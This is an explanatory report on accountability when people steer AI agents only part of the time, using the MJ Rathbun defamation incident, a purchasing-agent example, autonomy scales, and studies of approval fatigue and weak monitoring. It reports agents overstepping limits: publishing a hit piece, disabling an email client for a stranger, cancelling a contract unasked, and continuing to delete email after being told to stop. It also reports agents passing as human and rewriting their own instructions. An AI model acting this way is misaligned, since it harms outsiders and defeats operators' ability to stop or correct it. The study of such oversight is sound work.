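# Oversight and accountability when people steer AI agents only part of the time

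## What a partly automated actor is

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. As well as producing text, it can send email, edit files, run code and post to websites. Some people approve every step their agent takes. Others configure theirs, leave it running on a server and check on it occasionally. A hybrid actor is a person and an agent acting through one account or system, with the person steering only some of the time. When a hybrid actor causes harm, somebody has to work out what the person decided, what the software did unprompted, and who should answer for the result.

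MJ Rathbun was an agent of this kind. It ran in early 2026 on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, and its operator had assigned it to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's account of an ordinary day. Timers started the agent, and it checked GitHub, the site where programmers share and review code, for mentions of its name. It also looked for projects, submitted changes, answered comments and blogged about its work. A file of plain-English instructions set its character and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The operator sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want".

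That February, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib and writes The Shamblog, closed one of the agent's proposed changes. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him, as Willison (2026) noted on 12 February. A few days later the operator came forward anonymously and called the episode a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied having ordered the post or read it before it was published.

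### How such an agent runs

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that leading companies also differ in emphasis. OpenAI stresses that the system completes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. The paper groups the relevant qualities under interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break live OpenClaw agents, uses a simpler definition that is enough for questions of oversight. It defines an agent as a language-model system that can plan and act towards goals over multiple iterations. For oversight, it matters more which acts the agent carried out autonomously. Published scales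 of automation mostly grade whole systems, but an investigator usually needs to know about one act, and the same agent may do one thing on request and the next unasked.

The operator is the person who configures an agent and can instruct or stop it. Shapira and colleagues call this person the "owner" and use "non-owner" for anyone who can talk to the agent but has no authority over it.

A language model does nothing between requests, so something has to call it. In a scheduled wake-up, a clock does. OpenClaw's *How automations work* describes a scheduler that sits outside the model, keeps a list of jobs in a database and records each run. When a job comes due, the scheduler sends the model the job's prompt, and the software adds the agent's instruction files. The model then calls whatever tools it needs, and the run ends, often without a message to anyone. At the time of the matplotlib incident,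 the standard form was a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes. OpenClaw has since folded heartbeats into its ordinary scheduled jobs, but according to its *Heartbeat migration*, a newly set-up agent still gets a "Proactive check" every 30 minutes by default. Other products work similarly. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes idle sessions that wake without a new message, as often as once a minute.

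Shapira and colleagues found that scheduled jobs frequently failed to run, and a person would notice and either restart the job or message the agent to check its email. Most of the seemingly autonomous actions in their study still involved some human oversight. They were working with buggy software in February 2026, so the proportions may well be different now. Even so, a timer in an agent's configuration is poor evidence that no person was involved in a given act.

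Standing instructions are the goals, persona and rules that an operator gives an agent in advance. The agent applies them without being asked each time. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* recommends four parts for each programme of work: its scope, the triggers that start it, the approval gates where a person must sign off, and the escalation rules for when to stop and ask. The software loads this text at every session. A live order, by contrast, is a message about the current task.

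A directed act is one that a person specifically ordered or approved. An autonomous act is one that the agent chose under its standing instructions, without a person ordering or approving that particular act. One of OpenClaw's sample programmes, for social media, requires the owner to review every post for the first 30 days, after which a standing approval applies. A post that the owner approves on day 29 is a directed act, but the same post made on day 31 under the standing approval is an autonomous one. A reader of the account would see no difference, and the sample also instructs the agent never to identify itself as AI in public.

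Some acts are directed partly by the operator and partly by the agent. The live order "Respond how you want" asks for a reply but leaves its content to the agent. Standing instructions are also not always the operator's own words, because OpenClaw agents can rewrite their instruction files. MJ Rathbun's operator could not tell Shambaugh when the line about not standing down had been added or changed.

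### Four meanings of "responsible"

The question of who was responsible for the post about Shambaugh could have several right answers at once, because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four of them, adapted from a list by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

*Role responsibility* means having the tasks and the moral and legal duties that come with a position, such as a safety driver's duty to watch the road. A party can have this responsibility before anything has gone wrong.

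*Causal responsibility* means having brought about the outcome. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together were sufficient. By that test, the operator and the company that trained the model both helped cause the blog post, and so did its victim, Shambaugh, by closing the proposed change. The test is therefore too broad to be much help in dividing responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead treat causal responsibility as a matter of how much a party's choices affected the outcome, whatever its duties were. This graded sense is the useful one for hybrid actors.

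A person is *morally responsible* for an outcome when they are to blame for it. Porter and colleagues attribute an outcome to someone who was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. They hold that blame also requires the person to have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

*Legal liability* means being open to punishment or to a claim for compensation, and its conditions vary by branch of law. A crime generally requires prohibited conduct and a mental element such as intention or recklessness. In common-law countries, negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm caused by the breach and within the scope of the duty.

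These four do not always occur together in practice. Douer and Meyer observe that a person may hold the duty, and bear full legal responsibility for a bad outcome, while having contributed very little to it. Someone who must approve a machine's recommendations, with no independent information to check them against, is in roughly that position. *What's my role?* (2024) adds that the law can hold a party vicariously responsible without any causal contribution at all, the usual example being an employer who pays for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, which fits negligence well but vicarious liability badly. An AI agent is not a legal person and so is not an employee, but the example shows that a person can be liable for something they did not do.

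Accountability is the duty to explain an act and bear its consequences. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that the most basic kind of responsibility is the ability to give an intelligible account of oneself, by way of justification or excuse, and that Hart gave too much weight to what follows from wrongdoing. Accountability turns this ability into an obligation to somebody. The standard definition comes from the study of public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

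Bovens insists that transparency alone falls short of this, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. For example, MJ Rathbun's operator published the agent's instruction file, described the technical set-up and quoted some of the messages, which is more than many companies disclose after an incident. But the operator did so anonymously and chose when to do it, and nobody could demand more or impose consequences based on the answers.

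### Who may have to answer

Five parties often come up when people ask who is responsible for an agent's act, and each controls something different. The right-hand column draws on Shambaugh's account and on *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), which uses the incident as a test case for a theory of when accountability fails.

| Party | What it controls | In the MJ Rathbun case |
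|---|---|---|
| Operator | Standing instructions, live orders, permissions, the decision to stop the agent | One anonymous person |
| Deploying organisation | Whether to use agents, for what work, and who supervises them | None known |
| Developer of the model | The model's training and built-in limits | Several, since the operator switched between providers |
| Maker of the agent software | The scheduler, the default instruction files, the default security settings | OpenClaw, under a licence that disclaims liability |
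| Platform | Who may hold an account, and what the account may do | GitHub |

For a hobbyist, the operator and the deploying organisation are the same person. In a company they usually are not, and the employee who wrote the standing instructions may have had no say in whether anyone would have time to check the results. Other people can also be involved. Plugin developers supply parts of many agents, and a stranger may trigger the harmful act. Shapira and colleagues report a case in which an agent disabled its own email client at a non-owner's request, without its owner's knowledge. They ask whether the fault lies with the stranger, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the makers of the framework or the provider of the model, and leave the question open.

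Routine tasks raise the same difficulty. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a user who asks the agent to organise some project materials and send an update. The agent finds documents, writes a summary, picks the recipients and sends it. Suppose a confidential figure reaches the wrong person. No single decision accounts for the leak, because the request was vague, the search may have turned up a file it should have excluded, a plugin may have returned an outdated address list, and somebody had allowed the agent to send email without approval.

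The table does not include the agent. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks and be a cause, but cannot owe duties, deserve blame or be liable, because it is not a legal person and, in their view, cannot choose to act differently. Onlookers do not always see it that way. Nguyen and colleagues note that for more than a week the agent, acting under a name and profile that passed for human, was the only party anyone could see. They also report Shambaugh's estimate that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

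### Two questions

Who is accountable when a person steers an AI agent only part of the time? Can an observer tell the acts that person directed from those the agent took on its own?

Whether a person was steering the agent affects accountability because several of the conditions above depend on what that person knew and chose. If the operator ordered the attack on Shambaugh, it was a deliberate act with a software tool, and the blame is fairly clear. If the agent produced it unprompted, any case against the operator has to rest on a combative instruction file, the absence of any review before publication, or the decision to leave the agent running for six days afterwards. The conduct of the model's developer and of OpenClaw also matters more in that case. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or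 approved the post, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an agent. He thinks the exact scenario matters little, since in all of them personalised defamation has become easy to produce and hard to trace. That seems right about the danger to people in his position, but it does not help anyone who has to decide what should happen to this operator.

Still, an operator may be responsible even if the agent is proven to have acted autonomously, because the operator may have had a duty to supervise it or been able to foresee what it would do. If the operator is proven to have directed the act, others may also be responsible, such as a developer whose model wrote the attack on request. Even if a legislature made operators liable for everything their agents do, an investigator would still want to know whether a person gave the order, because the remedy for a malicious operator is different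 from the remedy for a badly written instruction file.

Finding the operator is another separate task. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) presents a method for tracing a harmful agent to the session and account behind it, if the agent runs on a vendor-hosted model. A successful trace would give a court or platform someone to question, but it would not show whether that person ordered the act, approved it or was asleep at the time.

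## Breaking an episode down by who decided what

An agent's act usually depends on several decisions, made at different times and often by different parties. Before MJ Rathbun's post about Shambaugh appeared, somebody had chosen the goal of fixing scientific software, somebody or something had written the line about not standing down, a message or a timer had started the session, and a model had composed the text. An investigator will learn more by examining each of these separately than by asking whether "the human" or "the agent" did it.

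An episode of this kind has up to eight steps:

1. *Setting the goal*: deciding what the agent is for.
2. *Writing the configuration*: giving the agent its standing instructions, its permissions and the rules on when it must ask.
3. *Triggering the session*: starting the model, through a message, a timer or an outside event such as an incoming email.
4. *Gathering information*: finding and reading the material on which the choice will rest.
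5. *Choosing the act*: settling on one course of action.
6. *Approving it*: agreeing to that act before it happens.
7. *Executing it*: sending the email, placing the order, publishing the post.
8. *Responding afterwards*: noticing the result, then correcting it or letting it stand.

The investigator marks each step "human", "agent" or "both", or "nobody" if the step never took place. "Agent" covers the model and the software around it, so if a timer started the session, the investigator marks the trigger "agent" and records the person who set the timer under configuration. "Both" means that a person and the agent worked on the step together. Engineers who studied undersea vehicles in the late 1970s called this sharing control, as opposed to trading control, where the person gives the whole task to the computer and may later take it back. If control changed hands in the middle of a step, splitting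 the step in two is clearer than marking it "both".

The record of a step marked "human" also needs to identify the person who made the decision. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent disabled its own email client after describing the reset as a "nuclear" option and asking for confirmation. Someone other than the agent's owner confirmed it twice. In other systems, software gives the approval. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes ClawdLab, a platform where agents propose research tasks, carry them out and vote on the results. Human observers can comment but cannot vote, so a task listed as accepted may never have had a person's approval.

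### A purchasing agent

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to buy its supplies. On Monday the purchasing manager, who is the agent's operator, tells it to keep supplies stocked and costs down. The manager also fills in its settings, which require approval for every order but do not cover contracts. The agent's login to the suppliers' websites happens to allow cancellations.

On Wednesday the agent presents a list of 40 orders, and the manager approves them all with one click. On Thursday night the agent finds a cheaper supplier and cancels the existing supplier's contract without being asked, which costs the company $30,000. It logs the cancellation but doesn't message anyone. The manager finds out on Friday, when the supplier calls.

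| Step | Wednesday: the 40 orders | Thursday: the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Human: Monday's instruction | Human: the same instruction |
| Writing the configuration | Human: orders need approval | Human: no rule on contracts, and a login that can cancel them |
| Triggering the session | Agent: a timer | Agent: a timer |
| Gathering information | Agent | Agent |
| Choosing the act | Agent: drew up the list | Agent |
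| Approving it | Human: one click for all 40 | Nobody |
| Executing it | Agent | Agent |
| Responding afterwards | Nobody: the orders stood | Human: on Friday, after the loss |

The orders are directed acts, though the manager contributed less to them than that label suggests. The agent had collected the stock figures, compared the prices and written the list, and the manager had nothing else to check the list against. The cancellation is an autonomous act, but the manager had more of a part in it than that term suggests, because the settings required a signature to buy a box of printer paper but not to end a contract.

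### Scales of automation

Engineers have graded the division of work between people and machines for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, with particular attention to semi-autonomous systems under human supervision. Their report is the source of a ten-level scale that researchers still cite. At level 1, the person makes all the decisions. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. At level 7, it acts and always reports afterwards, while at level 8 it reports only when asked. At level 10, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The 40 orders were at level 5 and the cancellation was at level 8.

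This scale mainly grades who has the final say and largely ignores where the information came from. Because it has a single dimension, any increase in automation has to appear as a loss of human control. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

In the same year Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The purchasing agent acquires and analyses information without help, needs approval for its decisions about orders, and places the approved orders without help. Suppose the company instead sent a clerk to count the stock and changed nothing else. The orders would still be at level 5 on the older scale, but the manager would have a figure that did not come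 from the agent, and could use it to check the list instead of merely accepting it.

The four functions cover the steps from gathering information to execution, but leave out the goal, the configuration, the trigger and the response. This omission matters much more for a language-model agent than for a machine whose designers settle its purpose before delivery, because the operator can change the agent's goal at any time with one sentence, and some agents can edit their own instructions.

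*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user. It illustrates them with a single request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, using the same model and tools at every level.

| Level | User's role | How the work on the request proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises on demand. |
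| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over any part. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views. The user can comment or pause it but cannot take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

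Their "operator" is a user who directs all the work, almost the opposite of the hands-off operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without user involvement, and treat it as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's abilities. By this definition, a very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has low autonomy.

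### Why one level for a whole system misleads

Assigning an agent a single level is a reasonable way to set rules before deployment, when nobody yet knows what the agent will do. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. After an incident, though, the level can mislead an investigator. The purchasing agent looks like a level 4 system, with the manager as approver. That description was accurate on Wednesday, but by Thursday night the manager was asleep and was at best an observer.

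The level also describes a system's design, and people may not use the system as the design assumes. The purchasing system stays at level 4 whether the manager reads all 40 orders or none. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4. They also point out that an agent that can earn money on its own after a user gives a simple approval has similar risks to a level 5 agent, which needs no approval.

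Measuring the level by experiment does not remove the difficulty. In the test that Feng and colleagues propose, an agent attempts a set of tasks with a user standing by. The user gives no help at first, then only approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. An agent could score low because its developer designed it to ask the user or because it is not good enough to finish alone, and the scale was supposed to keep these two properties apart. The result is also roughly an average over the test tasks, which may not include cancelling a contract.

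Autonomy levels from different scales are not interchangeable. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 of a six-level scale that Mirsky published in 2025. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks, such as sending email, but cannot reliably tell when a task is beyond it. A level 3 agent recognises its limits and hands control to a person unprompted. Going to a human at the right moment is therefore a sign of greater autonomy on Mirsky's scale, whereas on the scale of Feng and colleagues an agent that consults its user more is less autonomous. A report that an agent was "level 2" is of little use without the name of the scale, and even with the name, it does not establish what happened during the episode.

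### Coding real episodes

Shapira and colleagues studied agents that ran around the clock on their own virtual machines, with email accounts and unrestricted use of their tools. People still initiated most of the agents' actions and supplied most of the high-level direction. An agent could have kept a project going by writing a to-do list into the file that it read at each scheduled wake-up, but the agents very rarely did this. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions instead, and one agent, Ash, asked even when it had been told to act autonomously.

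The faulty scheduler may explain part of this. But after the team upgraded the software on 10 February, during the study, they still did not see the agents set up such routines without explicit instructions. The participants were also researchers trying to provoke failures, so they probably prompted the agents more than an ordinary owner would. Even so, an investigator needs separate evidence for the trigger before marking it "agent".

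People had to install much of the software by hand, but the same agents occasionally solved a long problem alone. One agent set up an email service over several hours, researching providers and correcting its own mistaken assumptions. A record of such a case should list "human" for the goal and "agent" for nearly everything that followed.

Weidener and colleagues report a similar mixture on Beach.Science, a companion to ClawdLab where agents post research ideas in a more open format. One of the two prototype runs they describe needed very little human intervention. In the other, an operator told an agent to develop a research question that it could test by computation. The agent formed the hypothesis, picked the tools, ran the analysis and assessed its limitations. The operator prompted it to look at intermediate results, told it when to post its findings and helped it install software. Weidener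 and colleagues call this guidance intermittent and mainly administrative, and conclude that the operator did not direct the science.

That conclusion is fair for the steps it covers, but humans had a larger role when all the steps are counted. The person who decided when to post a finding was also deciding to publish it. If the finding turned out to be wrong and another laboratory had relied on it, people would ask about that decision first. The agent also ran on a template that made it a specialist in peptide binding, supplied its skills, and set the standard an analysis had to meet before the agent reported it. Whoever wrote the template had therefore chosen the field and the standard of evidence before the session began.

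Leaving out the configuration is an easy mistake, because investigators naturally start with the messages sent around the time of the act, which may contain no order. On ClawdLab, an operator can give a critic agent a personality file that favours aggressively trying to refute other people's work. If that agent later harshly attacked a sound paper, that day's messages might include none from the operator. The opposite mistake is to treat the configuration as an order for everything that follows from it, as if the purchasing manager, by asking for low costs, had also asked for a contract to be cancelled.

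### Counting actions and weighing decisions

Another common mistake is to treat a share of the actions as a share of control. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) contains the best-known figures of this kind. It describes how a group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. It based these estimates on the operation's pace, request volume and activity patterns. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take.

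In its shorter account, Anthropic attributes 80 to 90 per cent "of the campaign" to the AI, dropping the qualification that the figure covers only tactical work. It puts human involvement at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

Several outside experts doubted the numbers. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model". She pointed out that humans supervised the critical decisions and had to correct the AI's errors, such as invented credentials. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but that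 it was new for an AI to largely orchestrate them.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of unit. At its peak the AI was making several requests a second, so the human share of requests would be close to zero. For one stage of the operation, Anthropic gives 1 to 4 hours of AI work against 2 to 10 minutes of human work, and for another, 2 to 6 hours against 5 to 20 minutes. In both, the human share of the time was between about 1 and 14 per cent. The human share of authorisations at the critical points was 100 per cent. All of these figures could be correct, but the last is the most relevant to who answers for a break-in, because the people who picked the victim and approved the attack could have prevented it by deciding otherwise.

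Weighing decisions is also difficult. The attackers approved each stage within minutes, relying on findings that the AI had written up and, according to Anthropic, frequently overstated. Their approvals, like the purchasing manager's click, therefore depended on the agent's information. Investigators may also disagree about which decisions were critical. A workable test is to ask whether a different decision at each step would have prevented the harm or greatly reduced it. Determining how much a person's involvement changed the outcome requires separate measures.

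In the purchasing example, different counts can support opposite conclusions. The agent carried out 41 transactions that week and the manager approved 40 of them, so the company could truthfully report human approval for 98 per cent. A critic could count every web page the agent opened and every form it filled in, compare these with the manager's single click, and report that the human did almost nothing. Neither count helps explain the $30,000 loss. It required both the agent's choice on Thursday night, which was one of the 41 transactions, and the missing rule on contracts in Monday's settings, which neither count includes.

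## Deciding when people step in, and keeping their supervision effective

An operator who cannot watch everything an agent does has to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. An agent that asks too rarely may do something harmful while no one is watching, but if it asks too often, the operator may start approving requests without reading them.

### Acting, asking or waiting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz worked out when software should act, ask or do nothing. In a mixed-initiative arrangement, either the person or the machine may start, take over or hand back a task. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to add meetings to the calendar.

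Horvitz compared the options by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let p be the probability that the user wants the act, given the evidence. The expected utility of acting is then

p × (value of acting if the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting if the user does not).

Asking and waiting have the same formula with their own values, and the software should take whichever option scores highest. Suppose an agent is unsure whether its user wants it to send a client a meeting invitation, and the outcomes have these invented values on a scale from 0 to 1:

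| Option | User wants the invitation sent | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The agent should wait when p is below 0.2/0.7 (about 0.29), act when p is above 0.8/0.9 (about 0.89), and ask when p is in between. At p = 0.7, for example, asking scores 0.87, acting 0.70 and waiting 0.58, so the agent should ask.

The thresholds change with the circumstances. If the user is busy and a question is more of a nuisance, the values for asking might fall to 0.7 and 0.6. Asking is then best only between about 0.57 and 0.67, and an agent that is 70 per cent sure should send the invitation without asking. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted act also does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which pushes the threshold for acting back up. That correction works for a calendar window that pops up on the user's screen, but an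 unwanted email to a client does the same damage whether the user is busy or not. For such acts, the rule can give an agent more freedom just when its supervisor is paying least attention.

To apply the rule, the software needs a reliable estimate of p and a value for every outcome. LookOut, which offered one narrow service, got p from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages and came with default outcome values that users could change. An agent with access to email and a command line can do thousands of different things, nobody has put a value on most of the outcomes, and the model that misread an instruction may also be the one estimating whether it understood. The values are also the user's own, so harm to an outsider such as Shambaugh counts only if somebody thinks to include it.

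The rule also assumes that the person thinks before answering. Suppose the user approves half of all unwanted invitations by reflex. The value of asking about an unwanted invitation then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and asking is better than waiting only if the agent's chance of being right is above about 0.55. An agent with even odds of being right would therefore do better to wait.

Horvitz also recommended doing less when unsure. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. Similarly, an agent can draft an email and leave it unsent.

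### Four arrangements

Operators rarely calculate thresholds. They usually settle in advance on one of four arrangements, or a combination.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each act | An interruption every time | Nearly every request approved, within seconds |
| Approval for listed kinds of act | Someone has to foresee which kinds matter | Harm from an unlisted kind of act, or exemptions that keep getting broader |
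| Review of a sample | Nobody sees most acts, and review comes after the harm | Outsiders report faults that reviewers missed |
| Alerts with power to interrupt | Someone has to be on call, and will get false alarms | Alerts that arrive after the act, or an agent that carries on when told to stop |

Requiring approval before each action gives people the most control in theory, but too many requests can make it ineffective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

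Listing the kinds of actions that need approval reduces interruptions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where, by default, an agent may read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It needs confirmation to submit a computing job or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, including to its own configuration. Any such list may omit actions that should need approval, as with the contract in the purchasing example.

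People may also find it hard to commit to rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed each action themselves blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. When a model screened the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to people, they blocked 53.9 per cent. People who wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action blocked only about 40 per cent (97 of 245).

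The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules themselves were not too permissive. But when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the acts that went beyond the task, compared with 40 per cent among people who reviewed every act individually. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, though the experiment cannot establish that. Some of the approvals were also reasonable. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

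Alerts are useful only if they come early enough and the stop button works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures. In 60 of them, a problem was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the act. In another 42, an attempt to stop the agent or hand control to a person failed, and in 25 of those the agent carried on, or did worse, after the user objected. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her email despite an instruction to confirm first, and did not stop when she told it to. Because the model has to interpret a "stop" message like any other text, a dependable stop control has to work outside the model, by ending the process or withdrawing its permissions.

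### Why rare intervention weakens supervision

Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies. An operator who no longer runs the plant loses the skill to run it and knows less about its condition when a crisis comes. Bainbridge added that even a motivated person can stay attentive for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens.

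Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the loss of awareness with a simulated car-navigation task. An expert system advised some participants and made the decisions for others. When it failed, people who had relied on full automation decided more slowly than people who had been working manually. The full-automation group had noticed the relevant information but understood it less well.

Reliable automation also makes people check less, which researchers call complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people several flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 80 per cent when its reliability kept changing. Automation bias is the related habit of relying on a machine's cue, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. In another simulated flight, Skitka,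 Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that people without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of events, while people with one responded correctly to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag.

Studies of automated driving measure how long people need to take back control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them to take back control in non-emergency conditions. This took them about 2 to 26 seconds. They were generally slower when they had been reading. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers with five seconds' warning reacted sooner than drivers with seven, but handled the situation worse.

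People supervising AI agents usually have more than a few seconds to respond, but they have to reconstruct more of what happened. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants had been warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

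In another pair of tasks the fault was obvious, because the checks failed and a comment explained why. This made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

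Experts who work with deployed systems report something similar over longer periods. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) drew on a literature review and 14 interviews and concluded that oversight degrades as agents prove useful. Operators review outputs less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and gradually hand over decisions they meant to keep. This field evidence is valuable because most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026).

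### How people supervise agents now

The largest body of usage data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them, a share that rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

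People accept almost all the permission prompts they see. The acceptance rate is 93 per cent in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97 per cent in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high rate does not prove that people are careless. If 1 request in 100 were bad, a perfect reviewer would accept 99 per cent. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the same agent presents, which suggests that they engage more with a plan than with a single command.

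To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support its own feature, and the testers were not working on projects they cared about, so people protecting their own files might do better. Even so, the decline over a session fits the older research on complacency.

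In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. A model screens the agent's actions, and the user hears about them mainly when the check keeps blocking the agent. A larger share of Claude Code's actions will therefore be autonomous.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to be more careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent, not significantly lower than for the other developers. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy showed no sign of compensating by checking actions more closely before approving them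 or by using more safeguards.

Anthropic interprets its own figures more favourably, saying that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when it matters. Among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Experienced users may therefore intervene less often per session but at better moments, even though they intervene more often per turn.

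This is plausible, and one click at the right time is worth more than 50 reflexive ones. But the usage data show how often people interrupted, not which bad acts they caught or missed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to test. The type of experience also matters. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who knew the programming language well were better at fixing hidden faults, but people who often used AI agents were not. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the faults and beginners 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Anthropic's later study of Claude Code also found that sessions succeeded more often when the user had more expertise in the subject. An organisation choosing someone to supervise a purchasing agent would probably do better to pick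 them for their knowledge of purchasing than for their knowledge of agents.

### How much a sample catches

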